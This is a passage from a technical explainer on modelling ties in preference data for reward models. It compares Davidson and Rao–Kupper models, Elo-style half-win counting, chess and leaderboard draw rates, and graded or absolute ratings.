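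The choice of ν affects the size of the learned gaps. With ν fixed at 1, Davidson's model turns the same 100 votes into a gap of 1.24 instead of 0.92. With ν fixed at 3, Rao–Kupper gives 0.90 instead of 0.69. A model in which equal responses tie half the time can only account for a tie rate of 30% by moving the two scores further apart. If ν is too low, the gap is too small. As Davidson's ν approaches zero, the gap shrinks to 0.62, the gap obtained by counting each tie as half a win.

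Fitting ν doesn't change which response scores higher. But a developer who trains to the optimum with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of A over B by about 9,500 with the fitted ν, compared with about 240,000 with ν fixed at 1. When the data include ties, there is little reason to keep ν fixed.

### People who use the tie option differently

Using a single ν means assuming that all annotators have the same threshold for declaring a tie, which is unlikely. One annotator may declare a tie whenever the choice takes effort, while another may see a tie as a failure to do the job.

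Suppose half the annotators never declare a tie and the other half follow Rao–Kupper with ν = 5, so they tie on two thirds of pairs of equally good responses. If both groups see the same pairs, a model with one shared ν modestly underestimates the gap between two responses, giving 0.88 when the true gap is 1.

The problem gets worse if the annotators do different work. Suppose the ones who never tie judge mathematics and the ones who often tie judge poems, in equal numbers, and the true gap is 1 in both. The best shared ν is now about 2.1, and the model estimates a gap of 1.45 for mathematics and 0.56 for poems. Reinforcement learning would then push much harder on mathematics than on poetry, only because the annotators who judged them differ in how often they tie.

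The obvious fix is to give each judge or kind of item its own ν. Statisticians have long made similar adjustments elsewhere in the model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) lists extensions that include characteristics of the judge or item, and others that treat some quantities as random effects (draws from a common distribution). Random effects suit annotators because someone with 20 judgements gets a threshold close to the average, while someone with 2,000 gets one based mostly on their own record. Luce's theory also allows the just-noticeable difference to change with the level of utility, so people might notice a mistake more easily in an excellent essay than in a poor one.

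Letting ν vary by prompt is riskier. Frequent ties on a prompt could come from nearly equal responses or from a high threshold, and a network that predicts both the scores and ν can fit the ties either way. Only wins and losses on similar pairs can distinguish the two explanations, and there may be too few of them when each pair has one vote, as in most reward-model data.

One person's answers are also related, but ordinary maximum likelihood treats them as independent. Agresti illustrates this with 53 students who compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Treating all the answers as independent gives fairly strong evidence that the drinks differ in appeal (p = 0.02). Allowing for each student having made three comparisons removes most of that evidence (p = 0.18), and the estimated gap between Coke and Classic Coke falls from 0.26 to 0.18.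 Agresti cautions against generalising from so small a sample, but the problem of treating related answers as independent also applies to preference datasets in which a few dozen contractors supply tens of thousands of labels.

A separate ν for each annotator still doesn't help with ties unrelated to the gap. Suppose one response is far better, with a true gap of 4, but a fifth of the annotators lack the knowledge to judge and declare a tie. If ν stays at the value from the typewriter ribbons, Davidson's model estimates the gap at 2.5 and Rao–Kupper at 1.8. In both models, ties count as evidence of similar quality, even when they come from lack of knowledge. This is a good argument for offering "can't compare" as a separate answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips.

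### Two models that fit alike

Davidson's model and the Rao–Kupper model usually fit the data about equally well, so fit is little help in choosing between them. Agresti compared extensions of both on the full ribbon data, in which the secretaries had also recorded how strong their preferences were. On a measure of misfit where a good model should score around 53, the extended Davidson model scored 48.2 and the extended Rao–Kupper model 49.8. A version with normal noise, in the style of Glenn and David, scored 54.8. All three ranked the ribbons in the same order.

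The two models do make different predictions about lopsided pairs. An upset is a judgement in favour of the response with the lower score. As the gap in scores, Δ, widens, both ties and upsets become rare, but the number of ties per upset levels off at ν² − 1 under Rao–Kupper and keeps growing under Davidson, where it is 2νe^(Δ/2). The ribbon data are far too small to show which prediction is right. The secretaries recorded 14 ties in 120 judgements of the four most lopsided pairs, where the fitted Rao–Kupper model predicts 13 or 14 and the fitted Davidson model about 15. A leaderboard with more than a million votes could provide a proper test.

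The two models also give different odds when an undecided judge keeps looking. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) suggests that when a judge finds two items equal, the pair should be shown again until the judge can decide, perhaps for only a few seconds at a time. If the noise in each look is independent and the gap is 1, the better item should eventually win at odds of 4.4 to 1 under Rao–Kupper and 2.7 to 1 under Davidson. Dropping ties from the data leaves the same odds among the remaining comparisons.

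A more basic disagreement is whether annotators should have a tie option at all. Fisher information measures how much one comparison reveals about the gap in quality between two responses, and doubling it halves the number of comparisons needed for a given precision. The table gives the Fisher information for two equally good responses, with ν known and set so that annotators who have a tie option use it half the time.

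| Model | Tie option offered | No tie option, undecided judges follow a faint leaning | No tie option, undecided judges flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Davidson | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Recording ties doubles the information under either model if undecided judges would otherwise flip a coin, as Liu and colleagues assume when they argue for offering a tie option. But a judge who can't quite see a difference may still pick the better response slightly more than half the time. In that case, the tie option helps a little under Rao–Kupper, but under Davidson it loses half the information the judge could have given.

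## The case for counting a tie as half a win

A developer can also keep ties without a three-outcome likelihood or an extra parameter by counting a tie as half a win for each response. Chess tournaments award a point for a win and half a point for a draw, and most rating systems use the half point in their calculations. Some of the first reward models trained on human comparisons used the same rule. The half-win rule is a tie-aware likelihood with the tie parameter fixed at one particular value.

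### One draw in the Elo system

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess in the late 1950s. After each game, a player's rating R changes by

K × (S − E).

S is the result, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets how fast ratings move. E is the expected score, which depends on the two ratings before the game:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − opponent's R)/400)).

This is the logistic function on a different scale, with about 174 rating points to one unit of the reward gap.

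Suppose a player rated 1700 draws with one rated 1500, and K is 20. The stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76, so the draw changes that player's rating by 20 × (0.5 − 0.76), or −5.2 points. The new ratings are 1694.8 and 1505.2. A win would have added 4.8 points and a loss subtracted 15.2, and the change after a draw is the average of the two. A draw between two players with the same rating changes nothing.

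### The same rule as a training loss

For a reward model, the half-win loss on a tied pair is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − ½, which is Elo's E − S after a draw, so Elo's update is one step of gradient descent on the loss, with K as the step size. The slope is zero when the gap Δ is zero and increases with Δ, so the loss has a single minimum at Δ = 0. The loss is 0.69 at Δ = 0, 0.81 at Δ = 1 and 1.55 at Δ = 3.

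The same formula gives the average loss when a coin flip names the winner, since half the flips have a loss of −log σ(Δ) and the other half −log σ(−Δ). Forced choice and the half-win rule therefore agree on average when undecided people choose at random, but forced choice adds noise. When two responses have equal scores, a coin-flip label pushes the scores apart with a slope of ½, while a label of 0.5 doesn't move them. After 100 coin flips on one pair, the split is typically about 5 percentage points away from even, which shifts the best-fitting gap by about 0.2, whereas 100 half-wins leave the gap at zero. Some researchers deliberately add coin-flip labels to teach a reward model to ignore spurious features, but for recording a tie, a 0.5 label has the same average effect with less noise.

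### The tie rate built into Elo

Elo's formulas give no probability for a draw. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out which three-outcome model would justify the update. They start from σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1 and square both sides:

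σ(Δ)² + σ(−Δ)² + 2σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) = 1.

The model assigns probability σ(Δ)² to a win, σ(−Δ)² to a loss and 2σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) to a draw, where Δ is the difference in reward. The negative log-likelihood of a win is −2 log σ(Δ), which is twice its value under Bradley–Terry. For a draw, it is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) − log 2, which is twice the value from counting the draw as half a win and half a loss, minus a constant. Fitting this model to wins, losses and draws is therefore the same as fitting Bradley–Terry with draws as half-wins.

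The model is like a game of two hidden rounds, each of which A wins with probability σ(Δ). A player who wins both rounds wins the game, and one round each is a draw, so evenly matched players draw half their games.

This is Davidson's model with ν = 1. At that value the denominator of Davidson's formula, λ_A + λ_B + 2√(λ_A λ_B), equals (√λ_A + √λ_B)², so

P(A wins) = [√λ_A / (√λ_A + √λ_B)]² = σ(Δ/2)².

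(Szczecinski and Djebbi leave the 2 out of the tie term, so their parameter is 2 when ν is 1.) The quantity inside σ is Δ/2, so the half-win rule gives exactly half of Davidson's gap. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

In the earlier example of 100 votes, the gap is 0.62 under the half-win rule and twice that, 1.24, under Davidson's model with ν fixed at 1. A developer who uses half-wins and halves β gets the same language model as one who trains on Davidson's gaps. The equivalence also applies to DPO. Chen and colleagues fixed ν at 1 in their Davidson version of DPO, so apart from a factor of two in the loss, they were running ordinary DPO with ties labelled 0.5 and half the β.

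The equivalence also changes how to read the model's predictions. If a reward model trained on half-wins scores A one point higher than B, then σ(1) = 73% is A's expected score, counting a tie as half a win, rather than the share of people who would choose A. The matching three-outcome model predicts that 53% choose A, 7% choose B and 39% see no difference.

### When evenly matched items don't tie half the time

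Suppose that Davidson's model is right but ν isn't 1. The half-win rule then learns a gap of

Δ/2 + log[(e^(Δ/2) + ν) / (1 + νe^(Δ/2))]

from a single pair with many votes. The table gives some values.

| Davidson gap | Half-win gap if equals never tie | If they tie 25% of the time | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.01 |

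More ties shrink the gaps between scores but have less effect on their order. In Davidson's model a tie contributes √(λ_A λ_B) to the likelihood, which gives each player's λ half the exponent it would get from a win. For any fixed ν, the scores therefore depend on the results only through each player's wins plus half their ties. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) explains that Davidson's model thus ranks players by their tournament score whenever every pair has played the same number of games. In such a tournament, the half-win rule gives the same ranking as Davidson's model whatever the tie rate, and only the spacing between scores changes.

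The smaller spacing may not be an error. Suppose A beats B five times, loses once and draws 94 times. Davidson's model gives a gap of log 5, or 1.61, as if the draws had never happened. The half-win rule scores the match 52 to 48 and gives a gap of 0.08. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* argues that draws are relevant to how far apart two players are, and cites a similar objection by the statistician H. A. David. When 100 people compare two responses and split the same way, the half-win gap also seems reasonable if the 94 undecided people valued both equally, but much less so if they couldn't follow either response and the six who chose were experts.

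About a quarter of Premier League games end in a draw, so English football is a practical test of the built-in 50% draw rate. Szczecinski and Djebbi rated the teams over ten seasons and used the ratings to predict the second half of each season. They measured the loss as the average of −log of the probability given to the actual result. They got particularly poor results when they used the 50% rate in the predictions. But when they kept the ordinary Elo ratings and used a 33% rate only for the predictions, the loss averaged 0.98 across the seasons, compared with 0.97 when they used a rate close to the true one for both the ratings and the predictions. Probabilities derived from a bookmaker's odds scored 0.95.

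So the half-win rule did little harm to the ratings, and most of the harm came from using its implied tie rate to predict ties. A developer could similarly train a reward model on half-wins, then fit the scale and the tie parameter on held-out votes.

### Draws between strong players

Football needs a different tie rate from the one built into Elo, and no single rate fits chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, first looked at 19,453 international tournament games between players within 200 rating points of each other. Draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, even after controlling for the difference between their ratings.

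Glickman's model adds one parameter to Davidson's. The log of the tie term becomes

β₀ + (1 + β₁) × average strength of the two players.

When β₁ is zero, this is Davidson's formula. When β₁ is above zero, stronger players draw more often. These β's are unrelated to the KL penalty. The model also includes the advantage of playing white. Fitting it to 24,888 US Open games from 2006 to 2019 gives a β₁ of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.14. In the fitted model, two players rated 1500 draw 24% of their games if neither has an advantage from colour. For two players rated about 1850, the paper reports 49%, but its formula gives 28%.

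The effect is modest, but including it clearly improves the fit. The full model had a DIC of 43,821, compared with 44,553 for the same model with a constant tie rate. Lower DIC is better, and a difference of 3 already counts as support. Glickman ran six such pairs of models, varying how they treated colour and the players' earlier ratings. Letting the tie rate vary improved the fit in every pair except the one that ignored both.

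Stronger players draw more often, and the effect is far larger in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and many consult chess engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, analysed 392,658 games from the International Correspondence Chess Federation. In the best-fitting model, two players rated 1500 draw 42% of their games, and two rated 2500 draw 95%.

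These figures show how counting ties as half-wins affects the estimated rating gap when the tie rate varies. Take two players 200 points apart, so that the stronger one wins 3.2 games for each loss. If their ratings average 1500, counting ties as half-wins in the fitted model's predicted results gives a gap of about 116 points. If they average 2500, it gives a gap of about 10 points, even though the ratio of wins to losses is the same. Elite players' ratings had stagnated under the federation's Elo-based system, and federation officials asked Glickman for a replacement.

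The system in use since 2023 lets the draw rate rise with strength, from 60% for players rated 1500 to 80% for players rated 2500. These rates are milder than the data support. The best-fitting version would have put many top players above 3000, which officials thought members wouldn't accept. With β₁ above zero, the new update would also raise both ratings after a draw between equals, because a draw suggests that both players are strong. Glickman overrode this in the federation's version by scoring a draw as exactly ½ in the update.

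For a reward model, the equivalent problem would arise if people declared ties more often between two good responses than between two poor ones. That's plausible for mathematics, where two correct solutions may differ little in quality while two wrong ones can fail in different ways. Labels of 0.5 would then shrink the gaps in reward most among good responses, which are mostly what a well-trained language model produces. Chess shows that the tie rate can depend on the level of the two competitors as well as the gap between them, but it doesn't show whether people judge text this way.

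### Draw margins and goal differences

Some rating systems don't use the half point. TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for online games, uses a draw margin instead. It models each player's performance as their skill plus noise, and a game is a draw when the two performances differ by less than the margin. This is the threshold idea of Glenn and David and of Rao and Kupper. Szczecinski and Djebbi point out that no choice of threshold turns such a model into Elo's, so choosing a margin over a half point means choosing a different account of how ties arise.

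The margin is one more number to set. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) varied it for ratings based on votes between chatbots. With a wider margin, the ratings predicted draws more accurately but wins and losses less accurately.

Football scores also show how large a win was. *G-Elo* (2020) calls Elo's implied draw rate of 50% "clearly unrealistic in most sports" and develops an Elo-style update from a probability model of the goal difference, grouped into categories. A draw is the middle category, between narrow defeats and narrow wins. A 5–0 win is stronger evidence of a wide gap in strength than a 1–0 win, whereas plain Elo treats the two alike. A vote between two chatbot responses usually doesn't include a margin, though annotators can supply something like it by grading how strongly they prefer one response.

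### Half-wins in early reward models

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip when people judged two clips equally good, and they explicitly compared their predicted rewards to Elo ratings. A clip's predicted reward was the sum of the predicted rewards for its moments, so a tie pulled the two clips' totals together without requiring any particular moment to match.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This assumption also reduces the effect of a tie between two clips that the model scores very differently. At a score gap of 4, the slope of the loss falls from 0.48 under the plain half-win loss to 0.11, so one careless "equally good" label distorts the model much less.

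The team also ran experiments with a simulated judge who always preferred the clip with more true reward. Points are rare in some Atari games, so many pairs of clips contained none and the judge declared them ties. The team noted in a footnote that ties still give the reward predictor significant information "as long as they are not too common". That makes sense for a judge who never errs, because a tie between two scoreless clips correctly shows that their rewards are equal. But a dataset made up mostly of such ties would contain little information about what earns points. The evenly split label was still part of the usual set-up in 2023, when *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* listed it alongside the two labels for a clear winner.

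The rule reached language models with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions by searching the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers and trained their reward models on about 16,000 of them. Labellers could rate two answers equally good overall, and the team gave these ties "soft 50% labels". They described the resulting reward as an Elo score. OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which published its paper the following year, dropped ties.

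Nakano and colleagues also counted ties as half a win in their evaluation, where their best model scored 56% against answers written by people who had used the same browser. If a fifth of the comparisons had been ties, the model would have won 46% and lost 34%, and leaving out the ties would have raised its score to 57.5%. Counting ties as half moves a result closer to 50% than leaving them out does, so it's the more cautious way to report a win.

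### Half-wins on chatbot leaderboards

Leaderboards apply the rule to far more votes. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena and formerly called LMArena, calculates its rankings with open-source software. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement describes a Bradley–Terry model with an extension that adjusts for the style of the responses, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, updated in April 2026, still names that software as the ranking pipeline. Bradley–Terry allows only a win or a loss, so such a leaderboard has to split a tie between the two models or leave it out.

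Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as both a win and a loss. If a tie adds one win and one loss while a clear vote adds only one win, each tie has twice the weight of a clear vote. The example of 100 votes would then become 80 wins to 50, with a gap of 0.47 instead of the 0.62 under the half-win rule. Counting every clear vote twice corrects the weights and brings the gap back to 0.62.

Leaderboard rankings are also less reliable than round-robin rankings because some pairs of models meet far more often than others. Arena shows new and leading models more often, then reweights the votes to avoid biasing the scores. If the reweighting makes pairs count more equally, it brings the data closer to the balanced case, where counting ties as half-wins gives the same order as Davidson's model.

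The best evidence against the half-win rule also comes from chatbot votes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* reports tests on three datasets of real votes, 30–40% of which were draws. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw improved prediction accuracy by 1–3%. It also gave a better trade-off between predicting draws and predicting wins and losses, so the gain didn't come simply from sacrificing accuracy on draws.

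Easy prompts could explain why ignoring draws improves leaderboard ratings. When a strong chatbot and a weak one both answer a simple question correctly, the voter declares a draw and the update moves their ratings closer together, although the draw reveals little about how they would compare on harder questions. A reward model has less of this problem because it scores each response given its prompt. It can learn that two answers to an easy question are equally good without changing its scores for the same chatbots' answers to a hard one. The gain from ignoring draws may therefore not carry over to reward models.

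## The case for asking how much better: graded preferences and absolute ratings

Dropping ties, splitting them and modelling them are all ways of handling answers that annotators have already given. Some researchers think information is lost earlier, because of the question annotators are asked. An annotator who is asked only which response is better gives the same answer, "A", whether A is barely better or far better. Asking how much better reveals near-indifference even without a tie option. If annotators instead score each response, no tie option is needed, because two equal scores are already a tie.

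### Turning a grade into a loss

In 2023 the Llama 2 team included the strength of a graded preference in the Bradley–Terry loss as a margin m, which it subtracted from the reward gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this loss with two later ones. The table gives each loss when A wins and lists the settings that developers chose by hand.

| Loss | Formula | Settings, strongest grade first | Treatment of a tie |
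|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | Forced choice |
| Scaled | −m log σ(Δ) | m = 3, 2, 1 | Dropping |
| Soft label | −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | Half-win rule |

The last column extends each scale down to no difference. Llama 2's lowest grade, "negligibly better/unsure", has a margin of 0, so the ordinary loss still favors whichever response the annotator chose. The scaled loss is multiplied by the strength of the preference, so a pair with zero strength has no effect. A soft label for a tie would be 0.5.

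The margin loss has the same form as the Rao–Kupper loss for a clear win, with m in place of log ν. But it lacks the Rao–Kupper term for ties, so nothing in it pulls two scores together. The margin also widens gaps that annotators called small. If 73% of people find A slightly better and 27% find B slightly better, the ordinary loss is lowest at a score gap of 1, while the loss with a margin of 1 is lowest at 1.64.

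The scaled loss weights each comparison by its grade, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Near-ties therefore have little influence, but a single label still pushes the gap between the two scores up without limit. Soft labels limit the gap, and only with them, of the three methods, does "barely better" count as evidence that the gap is small. A label of 0.65 is best fitted by a gap of 0.62, and a label of 0.95 by a gap of 2.94, so the weakest grade holds the two scores fairly close together.

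Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, and that developers have to guess the settings. There is no obvious reason why "better" should count twice as much as "slightly better".

### Several thresholds

Their alternative extends the Rao–Kupper model with more thresholds, which divide the possible perceived gaps into bands, one for each grade. The middle band, around zero, is the tie. If a grade's band runs from a to b, its probability is

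σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ).

Training fits the thresholds together with the scores. With only one grade on each side of a tie and thresholds at ±log ν, the model reduces to the Rao–Kupper model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the thresholds are at 0.4, 1.5 and 3, and at −0.4, −1.5 and −3. At a true gap of 1, about 12% of annotators call A much better, 26% call it better, 27% call it slightly better, 16% see no difference, and 20% prefer B to some degree. Training on one "slightly better" label pulls the gap toward 0.95, the middle of that label's band. A "better" label pulls it toward 2.25, and a tie pulls it toward zero. A "much better" label always pushes the gap higher because its band has no upper limit.

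This model preserves more information about an annotator's near-indifference than the hand-set losses do, because ties and slight preferences both limit the gap between scores. But Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap already falls in the right band, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor makes every label more probable, so training can increase the scores and thresholds without limit. They add a regularisation penalty to prevent this.

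They also test a loss that penalises a gap for being on the wrong side of any threshold. For a tie, the two thresholds nearest zero, at ±α, contribute −log σ(α + Δ) − log σ(α − Δ) to the loss. At α = 0, this is twice the half-win loss.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models match or beat those trained with the hand-set losses across several benchmarks. Their models predict the grade on new pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. This measure is lenient for studying indifference, because a prediction of "no difference" counts as correct for a pair labelled "slightly better".

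### Scoring each response on its own

With absolute ratings, say from 0 to 4, the developer trains the reward model to predict each response's score by minimising

(predicted score − annotator's score)².

If raters give two responses a 3, training pulls the model's predicted ratings for both toward 3. The tie therefore affects the model without any special rule. Unlike a tied comparison, equal ratings also show whether the two responses are excellent or useless.

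The drawback is coarseness. An annotator who slightly prefers one of two decent answers may still give both a 3, and the preference disappears.

### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

Comparing the formats fairly requires both kinds of judgement on the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities. They then compared the two on the six-grade scale that NVIDIA later reused for HelpSteer3-Preference, or marked "neither response is valid". The team left out a tie option to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior".

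Three to five annotators judged each task. The team excluded the "neither" answers and averaged the three grades that agreed most, as in HelpSteer3-Preference. It dropped the 10% of tasks where those three grades were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. It also excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, as low-confidence preferences that might add noise. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

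The scale has no 0, so these zeros are averages near zero, which require votes on both sides. Votes on both sides that are at most two points apart can only be −1 and +1. With three votes, every zero is therefore a two-to-one split among people who each called one response slightly better. Such a split is weak evidence of whether the responses are equal. When three annotators all choose "slightly better", a two-to-one split occurs 75% of the time if people in general are evenly divided, and 67% of the time if two thirds of them favour one response.

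The filtering raised Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement between annotators, from 0.489 to 0.878. Part of that rise is automatic, because the team selected the votes that agreed and removed the pairs where votes disagreed.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher score.

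| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five rated qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin loss | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled loss | 93.7 |
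| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best plain Bradley–Terry model are 0.3 points apart. Chance can move a score near 93 by about half a point on a test of this size, so neither format has a clear advantage. The combined method trains on ratings first and then on graded comparisons. Its score of 93.7 suggests that the two formats contain somewhat different information. The last row comes from moving the model's weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage.

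Grades helped when they were used to scale the loss, but made no overall difference when used as margins. In DPO, the benefit of scaling nearly disappeared. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the ordinary version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, each with a margin of error of two to three points.

The experiment provides little evidence about indifference, because every RewardBench task has a designated winner. A reward model could give equally good responses very different scores without lowering its benchmark score. The same group later stopped using RewardBench, partly because the top models already scored above 95%.

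### "About the same" in HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference also has zero-scored pairs, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues include them in the public release. NVIDIA says on the dataset's download page that a score of 0 means one response is "about the same" as the other, but no annotator chose that label. These zeros, too, come from averaging opposing votes, so a developer who treats them as recorded ties is training on pairs where annotators disagreed.

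NVIDIA's own code for preparing the data for DPO, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, effectively drops ties by using the first response as both the winner and the loser when the score is 0. The gap between a response and itself is always zero, so the loss stays at 0.69 and its gradient is zero, which means the pair takes up space in training without affecting the model. Passing both responses to the trainer with a label of 0.5 would have pulled their scores together.

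HelpSteer3 also shows how much grades can vary between groups of annotators. The general, science and coding annotators, all managed by one company, most often gave grades near "better". The multilingual annotators worked for another company, and their averaged grades clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the reason, a scaled loss would give more weight to one company's habits. Fitting a single set of thresholds would also distort the gaps, as a shared tie parameter does when some annotators rarely declare ties.

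### What finer labels buy

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical argument for grades. It gives each label a number between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win, and uses the soft-label loss. It requires only that, for every pair, the average label equals the share of people who prefer A.

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Labels that are 60% wins and 40% ties meet the condition, because 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Labels that are 80% wins and 20% losses also meet it. The condition does not fix the tie rate, but it requires a tie to count as exactly half a win.

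Liu, Pan and colleagues call this assumption no stricter than the usual one about binary labels, but it can fail when the usual one holds. In the Rao–Kupper model, if the gap is 1 in A's favor and equal responses tie half the time, the average label is 0.68. If the undecided judges would follow a slight preference when forced to choose, 73% of all judges would pick A. The average label is then too low, so the learned gap is too small.

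When the condition holds, finer labels contain less noise. In the example, a win-or-loss label has a variance of 0.16, while a win-or-tie label has a variance of 0.06. The paper's theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. If adding randomness to a finer label can produce the coarse one, as when a coin flip replaces a tie, the Rademacher complexity is no higher with the finer label than with the coarse one. This tightens the bound on the error on new data, but doesn't guarantee that the error itself falls.

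To test the theorem, the team used a strong reward model's scores to label about 77,000 pairs at different levels of detail. They trained two small models on each set of labels and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

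Most of the gain came from adding a tie label. On held-out pairs from the training data, accuracy rose by less than a point from the coarsest labels to the finest.

A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
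| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties helped on held-out pairs, but the RewardBench results are mixed. Training on ties alone failed, since a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. Surprisingly, replacing a quarter or half of the clear pairs with ties did little harm. The total number of pairs was fixed, so each tie replaced a clear pair, whereas a developer who keeps existing ties doesn't have to give up any clear pairs.

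A model made these ties, and they met the condition by design. The team also adjusted the labels so that about half the data would be ties, far more than in most human datasets. The experiment shows that a tie can be useful when it means a small gap, but it doesn't show how often human ties mean that.

Liu, Pan and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model as needlessly complicated, because a reward model doesn't have to predict ties and because five grades would require two more parameters. But Afsharrad and colleagues show that those parameters can be learned during training. The soft-label approach also requires someone to choose numbers, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues would tell annotators to choose that grade when they think 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's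 preferences as well as report their own.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected the two independently, with ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons that allowed "equal". The formats agree when the higher-rated response wins the comparison or equally rated responses tie. They disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

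These figures count a pair as a disagreement even when only one of the formats produced a tie, so the formats produced opposite winners less often than the figures suggest. Still, random answers spread evenly over the three outcomes would disagree 67% of the time, which isn't much higher. The responses in inconsistent pairs were closer in perceived quality than those in consistent ones. Bansal and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to denser responses but favoured accuracy when comparing two side by side.

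The team asked GPT-3.5 about each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded "equal" if its preference flipped. Such a tie may show only that the order influenced the model.

HelpSteer2-Preference gives a milder picture. Its published percentages imply the following split of all tasks.

| | Preference averaged to zero | One response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Equal helpfulness ratings | 14.6% | 12.2% |
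| Different helpfulness ratings | 7.4% | 65.8% |

In about a fifth of tasks, one format gave a tie and the other did not. When annotators gave two responses equal helpfulness ratings, they still preferred one 45.5% of the time. Equal ratings are therefore weak evidence of indifference, at least on a five-point scale. The two formats were highly correlated (0.90), but annotators rated both responses just before comparing them and may have tried to be consistent.

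The evaluation format also affects which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several responses. When people compared the picks with a reference, the comparison-trained model improved on the base model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the picks, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. The team had removed "equal" pairs from the comparison training data on the grounds that "one cannot learn from such examples", although earlier reward models had learned from them using the half-win rule.

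One problem with ratings is that people use the scale differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Two equally good responses can end up more than a point apart if a generous annotator scores one and a strict annotator scores the other. Having the same person score both removes the effect of constant differences in generosity, but not the effect of differences in how widely people spread their scores.

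In that study, annotators agreed more with the consensus when making comparisons (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when giving ratings (0.71 to 0.87). But the share of comparisons that each annotator called a tie ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

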